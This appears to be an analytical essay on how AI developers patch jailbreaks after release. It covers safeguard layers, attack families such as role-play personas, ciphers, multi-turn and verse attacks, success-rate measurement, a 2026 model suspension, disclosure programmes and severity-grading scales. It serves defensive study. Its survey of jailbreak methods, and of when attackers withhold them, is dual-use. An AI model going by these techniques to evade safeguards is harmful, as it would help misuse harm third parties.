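# Patching jailbreaks after release, and whether generating attacks in advance can replace it

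## How a released model is defended and how the patching cycle runs

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to written requests with text, computer code and, increasingly, actions on a computer. Before a release, developers work for months to make them refuse harmful requests, such as for help with building a bomb or breaking into a company's network. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a harmful request from leading to a harmful result. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

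People were sharing jailbreaks online in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Developers usually respond with a patch, a change to the safeguards made to block one particular jailbreak. The reactive patching cycle repeats when someone finds a jailbreak that the patch does not cover and the developer patches that one too. An alternative is attack synthesis, in which developers generate attacks by machine before outsiders find them and test or train the safeguards against those attacks. Whether this could replace patching depends on what the safeguards consist of, what a patch changes in them and how attacks have developed so far.

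### Universal jailbreaks, narrow jailbreaks and prompt injection

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a malicious prompt into an exploit, which is the wording that defeats the safeguards, and a payload, which is the harmful request. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with most harmful payloads in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, while a narrow jailbreak works with only one or a few. Universal jailbreaks spread more easily because a stranger can take the exploit and swap in their own payload. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation have been universal.

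Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the model Claude Fable 5, describes a weaker grade of jailbreak, called "minor", which only lets through requests that the safeguards blocked as a precaution and that were probably harmless. People do not always agree on how to classify a finding. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after it came out in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

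Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the two often occur together. It means planting instructions in a message, web page or file so that a model disobeys the party it should obey. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes the two as separate steps in a computer intrusion, where injection gives the attacker access and jailbreaking then removes the model's constraints. If an assistant is normally allowed to send email, a hidden line in a web page that makes it forward its user's email is an injection without a jailbreak. A user who talks a chatbot into writing malware has jailbroken it without injecting anything. Older work uses the terms more loosely. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists "prompt injection" among the techniques inside jailbreak prompts, meaning an order to disregard earlier instructions.

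### The layers a request passes

The first defence is safety training, which changes the model itself. After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a model has broad abilities but no built-in habit of refusing. Developers then train it further on examples of good refusals and use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that people or another AI system prefer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the large developers that belong to the forum, acknowledges that these methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities in place, so the model still has the knowledge if a refusal fails.

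Safety classifiers are separate systems, usually smaller than the model, that can block a response. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer, in some systems while the model is still producing it, so that the developer's software can cut it off partway. A developer can build either one by instructing an ordinary language model to judge texts, which is quick to set up but slow and expensive when traffic is heavy. The developer can also train a model specifically for the job, which takes longer but is cheaper to run. Activation classifiers, also called probes, work on the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text. They add almost no delay and can detect harmful content even when the text itself looks harmless.

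Every classifier needs a threshold, and setting one means accepting some false positives, harmless requests that get blocked. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on many requests it knew were probably benign, so a request had to look very clearly safe to pass. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking the model "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

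Other layers act after the conversation. Developers keep logs, search them automatically, send flagged cases to human reviewers and ban accounts. This can reveal patterns that no single exchange shows, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, but it cannot undo an answer already given. Monitoring also depends on stored data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with this model in order to study jailbreaks, and lost some goodwill by doing so. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, monitoring exposed a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The same report cites experts who doubt the method because traffic is enormous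 and companies hesitate to ban legitimate customers.

Finally, a developer can restrict who gets the model by checking identities or by offering different versions to different users. Mythos 5, for example, runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Developers can repair some layers much faster than others. Bans take effect at once, and a change to a threshold can too. Rules for handling flagged requests are nearly as quick to change. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on a Tuesday, it planned to degrade the model's answers to requests aimed at building rival models without telling the user. After an outcry, it dropped the secrecy on Wednesday evening. Updating a trained classifier takes longer. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week in an experiment, and Anthropic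 trained and deployed an improved one in under three weeks in June 2026, after the US government had forced it to suspend Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. When Anthropic had to redraw the line between allowed and forbidden biology questions, it needed several weeks just to rewrite the rules behind the classifier. Probes are quick to retrain, but developers generally have to retrain them for every new version of the model.

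Piet and colleagues note that retraining a frontier model takes so much time and money that the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. An urgent patch is therefore likely to change a classifier or a rule, which is faster to update, and the model's own training may catch up in a later version.

All of this assumes that the developer still runs the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can copy the model and remove its safety training, and the company cannot patch those copies.

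### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one simple kind of attack, a single persuasive message with no second try, succeeded 3% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% of the time against Fable 5.

Whether a determined attacker gets through depends on the number of permitted attempts as well as on these success rates. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3%, ten tries give about a 26% chance and a hundred give about 95%. At 0.42%, a hundred tries still give about 34%. Real attempts are not independent, since successes may cluster on a few badly guarded requests while others never yield, so the formula can overstate the danger for any particular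 request.

The rate also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. The red-team study required votes from at least four of five judge models; requiring only three would have produced the same or higher figures. Crude judges are far less accurate. *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt*, from a little-known testing project called Failure First, compared a keyword check with manual validation. The keyword check reported 32% success on Llama 3.2 and 80% on DeepSeek-R1, but the corrected figures were 16% and 36%. Many of the responses it counted as successes were confident and on-topic but contained nothing of substance. *JailMeter* (2026) proposes a stricter judge to address this problem, requiring concrete and complete content that matches the original request.

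A third check is how often the model answers forbidden questions without any attack. Shen and colleagues report an average success rate of 68.5% for jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, across 13 categories of forbidden question. The model answered 41% of the same questions when asked plainly. In political lobbying it answered 97% without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks lowered the rate to 90% because some were so badly designed that they provoked refusals. In illegal activity, where the model refused most plain questions, jailbreaks raised the rate from 5% to 52%.

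### The stages of the cycle

Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, normally happens before a release. The work after release follows a fairly regular sequence.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A trained model, its safeguards, the findings of red-teaming | A live system that outsiders can probe |
| Discovery | The live system, older jailbreaks, time and ingenuity | A working jailbreak, shared or kept private |
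| Report | The jailbreak and examples of what it produced | A claim in the developer's hands |
| Reproduction | The claim | A confirmed jailbreak with an estimate of its breadth, or a rejection |
| Patch | The confirmed jailbreak, often with variants of it | A changed rule, classifier or training set |
| Retest | The changed safeguards, the old jailbreak, a set of harmless requests | A block rate, a false positive rate, an updated live system |
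| Next discovery | The updated system, and the knowledge of what has stopped working | A jailbreak outside the patch |

This sequence can fail at several points. Some people who find a jailbreak keep it secret so that they can use it before the developer fixes it. Developers do not always patch the jailbreaks that are reported to them. LayerX, a security firm, told Anthropic in spring 2026 that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be carrying out an authorised test, and the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it would also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. A developer who retests a patched model with only the reported prompt does not learn whether similar prompts still work.

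### Attack families, 2022 to 2026

Jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness form an attack family, even if their wording differs. New families have appeared steadily since 2022, and some old ones remain.

Role-play personas came first, with users asking the model to play a character with no rules. These prompts exploited the fact that an instruction to stay in character could outweigh the model's training to refuse. Shen and colleagues traced the best-known family of these prompts to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023 and found that variants spread to other forums within about a month. They also found that persona jailbreaks are very close in meaning to the ordinary prompts people write for games and stories, which makes them hard to filter out.

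Some jailbreaks used unusual encodings, such as ciphers, or rare languages. They worked because the model could read these well enough to answer but had seen few refusals in them during safety training. Such attacks are still in use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the jailbreaks relied on ciphers.

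In 2023, researchers with access to a model's internals began using programs to search for strings of characters that suppressed the model's refusal when added to a request. The strings could look like gibberish, and they showed that input no person would think to write can make a model comply. Piet and colleagues excluded these attacks from their threat model because they considered them resource-intensive, dependent on expertise, and rarer in practice than prompts that people write themselves.

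A model takes cues from whatever its prompt contains, so a very long context can let attackers include enough misleading material to outweigh the training to refuse. Length probably matters because it allows more of this material. The evidence for an effect of length itself is thin. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (2025) reports that susceptibility varies with prompt length and that the effect differs between models. Shen and colleagues studied the much shorter jailbreaks of 2023, which averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They found only a weak correlation between length and success, 0.156, which was not statistically significant.

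Gradual conversations spread an attack over many mild turns, which exposed the weakness of safeguards that judged one message at a time. Attacks in verse, which made the news in 2026, needed no technical skill. Researchers in Italy got past the protections of 31 AI systems by phrasing requests as poetry, which suggests that the refusals depended more on the requests being in ordinary prose than on their content. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that poetry was only one example and that nearly any change of style might work.

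### How long public jailbreaks keep working

Shen and colleagues compiled the most detailed record of the early years. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and identified 1,405 jailbreaks dating from December 2022 to December 2023. The earliest of the five most effective jailbreaks had stayed online for more than 240 days, though this does not show that it still worked at the end of that period.

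Shen and colleagues separately tested how well the jailbreaks worked, using 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of related jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate barely changed between the March 2023 version (68.5%) and the June version (67.1%), then fell to 10.3% on the November version. Forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded about equally often on all three versions (41.0%, 41.3% and 41.6%), which means that OpenAI had not made the model stricter in general. The November version also refused simple arithmetic when it was placed inside a known jailbreak prompt. The researchers inferred that an undisclosed safeguard was recognising the jailbreak prompts themselves.

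The best surviving prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time on the November version. Adding random typing errors to a tenth of the words raised the best rate to 85.7%. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original rate. A prompt from early 2023 thus worked for somewhere between three and eight months in its original form, and considerably longer when misspelled.

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a dataset covering February to December 2023. When they did not retrain it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts was enough to keep up with this slow decline. However, the test assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, and it covered only single messages written by hand.

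Newer measurements mostly show old jailbreaks failing faster with each release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports on the catalogue of 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks. Of its entries, 130 still worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on the next model, Opus 4.8, and 11 on the one after that, Fable 5. The catalogue is unpublished, and the company sells a scanner built for such tests. The suspension of Fable 5 also cut the last run short, so 11 is a minimum. *JailMeter* similarly reports that, across 12 models from the GPT and Llama series, 11 published methods were less effective on newer models, although larger models were sometimes more susceptible because they followed complicated prompts better. Xander Davies, a professional red-teamer, gives a rougher measure in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. His team broke one model in about ten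 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later.

Newer models do not always resist attacks better. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of AI-written code, cites work by Liu and colleagues in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen models did not consistently improve resistance to attack. In the red-team study, the one-message persuasion attack succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1. That study also helps to explain why the catalogues look so encouraging. Fixed attacks from the older literature almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while persuasion and attacks that adjust to the model's replies accounted for 94% and 97% of the confirmed jailbreaks on the two models, respectively. Because a catalogue replays old prompts word for word, it measures how long a particular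 wording keeps working, and the underlying weakness can remain after many wordings have stopped working.

Public lifetimes may also mislead because attackers choose what to reveal. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay, sets out a simple model of this choice. It assumes that a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so that its chance of still working after a delay of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/*h*). It also assumes that misuse becomes more valuable as models improve, with the value after the delay equal to 1 + Δ/τ, where τ is the number of months in which capabilities double. The attacker's expected gain is the product of the two, which is greatest at a delay of *h*/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that is negative. With the essay's estimate of about 4.3 months for τ, waiting is worthwhile for any half-life above three months, and a half-life of a year makes the best delay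 about thirteen months. The half-life is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for jailbreaks that their owners keep secret. The linear growth in value is also a guess, as the essay notes. If even a few well-funded groups reason this way, public collections are a biased sample that leaves out the jailbreaks their finders expect to last.

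## From report to patch: how developers learn of jailbreaks, rank them and fix them

Developers can patch only the jailbreaks they know about. Their response to a report depends on who sent it, how serious they think it is and how many ordinary customers a fix would annoy. In June 2026, one report led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The case is unusually well documented, partly because Anthropic later described its patch in some detail.

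### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a state body that tests models), several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. Anthropic said in its statement on the suspension that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

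Researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak. They sent the model requests that resembled ordinary code repair, and it identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The weakness arises because a flaw in a program has to be found before anyone can either repair or exploit it.

The US government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

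Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says this classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Some increase was likely because the technique closely resembled debugging.

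On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### The safety margin

Much of the argument about Fable 5 turns on what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Security work is hard to police because most of it is dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders do the same things for different ends. In a post that followed the model's return, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

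- Prohibited use helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and sabotaging a water supply.
- High-risk dual use covers professional work that imitates an attack, such as penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic blocks this too until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.
- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
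- Benign use includes debugging, secure coding and the analysis of logs.

The classifiers are meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests. The safety margin is the set of other requests they block as a precaution, which includes a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

A made-up example shows how the margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score, real harm begins at 70, and the classifier blocks everything from 70 upwards. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 10 points will let through a harmful request that would otherwise score 75. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40, the same jailbreak lets through only harmless requests, those that would otherwise score between 40 and 50. To get a harmful request through, the attacker now needs a jailbreak that lowers scores by more than 30 points, the width of the margin. Real requests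 don't fit so neatly on one scale, and a jailbreak that hides the subject altogether, as a cipher may, could lower scores by far more than 30 points.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, which made the model less useful to users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% when evaluators counted refusals as failures. Its rank fell from second to 94th. Because the test covers science, the drop probably reflects the biology and chemistry safeguards more than the cyber ones. The effect was much smaller on another test, Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%.

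Anthropic has since adjusted the margin in both directions. In August it redrew the biology boundary so that the classifier triggers on many fewer benign requests. For Fable 5.1, released in September, it chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Anthropic nevertheless reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5, another of its models, has. If a classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it can trigger on fewer harmless requests even with a wider margin.

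### The dispute over Amazon's finding

Anthropic considers the finding minor. It says that the vulnerabilities were few, simple and already known, and that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique unlocked only routine defensive work that falls within the safety margin. The company also argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

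The government's reasoning is known mainly through Anthropic, the company it acted against, which said that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The wider mood may explain some of the severity, because people who expected AI to transform cyberattacks soon would have had little patience with any hole in the safeguards around a model as capable as Mythos 5. Later that month, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*, that the intelligence services of five English-speaking countries expected frontier models to transform cyberattacks within months. The US cyber defence agency, citing AI, had also cut the time officials had to deal with serious flaws in government networks to three days.

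Anthropic's verdict does not fit well with its own categories. It lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet Fable 5 generated a demonstration of one. The safeguards seem to have failed to stop something they were meant to block, even if the result was useless to an attacker. The comparison with weaker models shows that they could match the output in Amazon's report, but not what the same technique would have produced against harder targets. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it does not describe any tests on such targets.

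Most of the record is Anthropic's own account. Satter independently confirms that the government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access over alleged national security concerns. The hours of testing, the comparison with other models and the 99% figure all come from Anthropic. Anthropic also says that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

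Outside testing gives some support to the claim about universal jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026) describes a comparison of four models, published on 29 July by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models. FAR.AI assembled more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 combinations of them against each model. It counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200. The result covers only public techniques. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but other researchers have found one.

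On this evidence, the finding probably helped attackers very little, and the recall looks disproportionate. Even so, one team used requests resembling everyday programming work to find a gap that remained after thousands of hours of red-teaming.

UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final version blocked the jailbreak. Judged by breadth alone, this finding was far worse than Amazon's. Yet GPT-5.5 was on the market in June, when Anthropic cited it to show what any customer could already do. Mythos 5's greater ability may justify the difference in treatment, but there was no agreed way to compare the severity of a broad jailbreak of one model with that of a narrow jailbreak of a stronger one. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the US government the safeguards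 it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently.

### How reports reach developers

Before a release, developers learn of jailbreaks from their own red-teamers, from outside researchers they pay through bug bounties, and from public bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. By January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak against one of Anthropic's defences, though testers still found narrower ones. Where universal jailbreaks become this rare, most reports a developer receives will describe a single technique that works on a few tasks. Each report comes from a different finder with different evidence, and is easiest to handle as a separate case.

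Many people who find jailbreaks in released models have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the obstacles in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the submission by criteria the researcher cannot see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Researchers also take a legal risk, because probing a model for harmful answers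 violates its usage policy and the usual protections for security research may not apply.

SpaceXAI tells people to report problems with its models by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One lets users give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement. The other is a form for legal complaints, where Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has room to describe the jailbreak method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also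 dispute that fixes require long-term efforts, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

Google is probably right that no single bug report will fix a deep weakness, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions written in cipher. That is a good reason to do long-term work but not to reject reports, because the people doing that work need examples of attacks that still succeed.

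The non-disclosure agreements make it harder to deal with whole families of jailbreaks. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. If a technique works on several companies' models, a finder who has signed one company's agreement may not be free to warn the others. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Under the older custom in software security, finders withheld a flaw from the public for a few months while the company fixed it, but could privately alert others affected.

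Anthropic's newest programme is closer to that custom. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for companies, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may tell other developers straight away, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure after the suspension. They reason that the company's rules for weapons-related jailbreaks, which are at least as dangerous, have stayed restrictive.

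Many finders who dislike the terms post their jailbreaks on X instead, which gives everyone the technique before the developer has a patch. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on a black market. Others keep their jailbreaks private, so the reports developers receive and the public collections probably both leave out many of the most durable techniques.

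Companies can make up for some of this by telling each other what they find. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. The Forum's *Progress Update* notes that the arrangement is voluntary. Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish this information.

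SpaceXAI is missing from the list of members, and its Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's comparison. The testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for it, at about $58 for a working one. They found 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. An attacker blocked by one developer can switch to a model like these, which limits any patch's benefit beyond the model it protects.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one public standard, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and let finders publish after a limited embargo. It would also publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several US universities released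 FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI systems into that centre's process, but developers' participation is voluntary. For families of related jailbreaks, the main advantage of a clearinghouse is that one office would see reports about many models and could notice that they share a cause.

### Why the smallest sufficient fix is attractive

A developer that receives a report usually decides alone how serious it is. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable and do not guarantee that they will act. They also like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testers, which gives them a reason not to admit to a serious jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that companies have tended to describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparison with their previous model. Outsiders have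 little to check these descriptions against. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index, a grade that signals "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

Fear of lawsuits may have the same effect. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this explains some of developers' silence toward people who report jailbreaks. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. The same fear would discourage developers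 from looking for jailbreaks similar to a reported one, because the search would produce a list of weaknesses they knew about and had not yet fixed. No published evidence shows that a developer has acted on this fear.

Developers also have to consider how long a fix will take. The government lifted the export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic had built a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report. Each extra week spent looking for related techniques could have meant another week without a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer that learns of a jailbreak shortly before a launch faces a similar choice between blocking only the reported technique and delaying the launch to look for related ones.

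A narrow fix also irritates fewer customers. A classifier generally has to block more kinds of request to cover a whole family of jailbreaks, and the false positives from successive patches add up. Customers notice a refused request at once and complain, but nobody sees the misuse that a broader fix prevented. Anthropic received such complaints about Fable 5's filters within a day of launch, and has since reduced false positives in both biology and cybersecurity.

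Some incentives favour broader protection. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin before launch, knowing it would frustrate users, and that margin also protects against minor jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. The suspension was also expensive enough to make any developer think about how to avoid another.

### Scales for grading severity

Software companies have long ranked ordinary security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need something similar, because people will never fully solve the problem and so have to decide what to fix first.

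In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score, 4, goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
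- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

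The grader adds the four scores to get an initial level. Reviewers cannot lower this level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a grave flaw in widely used software, combines dangerously with other open findings, or exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops immediately and the finding is rated CJS-0.

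A hypothetical, harmless finding shows how this works. A hobbyist notices that a model refuses to discuss a flaw in an old calendar program, although the program's makers fixed it years ago and every free scanner detects it. He rephrases the question, gets an answer and posts the wording on a forum. His trick scores 0 for breadth because it works on only one flaw. It scores high for ease of weaponization, since anyone can repeat it in a single message, and it gets the maximum score for discoverability. These scores don't affect the result, because an attacker learns nothing that a free scanner would not reveal. The capability gain is therefore 0, and the finding is rated CJS-0.

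The score also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have scored well above zero, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would probably also score CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything in the report.

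The Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it is meant to help developers and researchers rank successful cyber jailbreaks and decide which to fix first. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, it is strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but the article does not confirm that the company contributed to the new text.

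| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity (July draft) | Jailbreak Rating Framework (Version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, with a top score of 4 | Capability gain, from 0 to 3; a 3 means roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on a single vulnerability | Capability scope, from 0 for one specific action or target to 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
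| Effort to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment, from 0 if experts must steer the model to 3 if a novice can start an automated attack |
| Effort to find | Discoverability | Ease of discovery, from 0 if the search needs great expense or privileged access to 3 if anyone can look the technique up |
| How the scores combine | The sum of all four sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise | The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood; the total gives a rating from low to critical |
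| Role of capability gain | A score of 0 ends the grading | Acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |

The Forum kept the four questions and the moving baseline, and mainly changed how scores are calculated. It stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful and falls under ordinary policies and security ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

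0DIN, the company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, grades them on a different principle. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*)

where *V* is the share of tested companies whose models the technique defeats, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and *F* is the average fidelity of the output. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains that fidelity measures how much prohibited content the model actually produces. In 0DIN's own example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, transfers to two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80%, which gives 6.95 out of 10. Breadth of one kind or another makes up 70% of the score. A jailbreak that produces perfect output but works on one model of ten, at one company of five, and on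 one subject only, would score 3.65.

### Whether ranking helps to repair whole families

All these scales give higher scores to broader jailbreaks, which favours families of jailbreaks. A developer that follows them will attend to a technique that works on many tasks before one that works on a single task. Anthropic's rule about abilities that take a long time to patch also directs reviewers to weaknesses that a quick fix will not remove.

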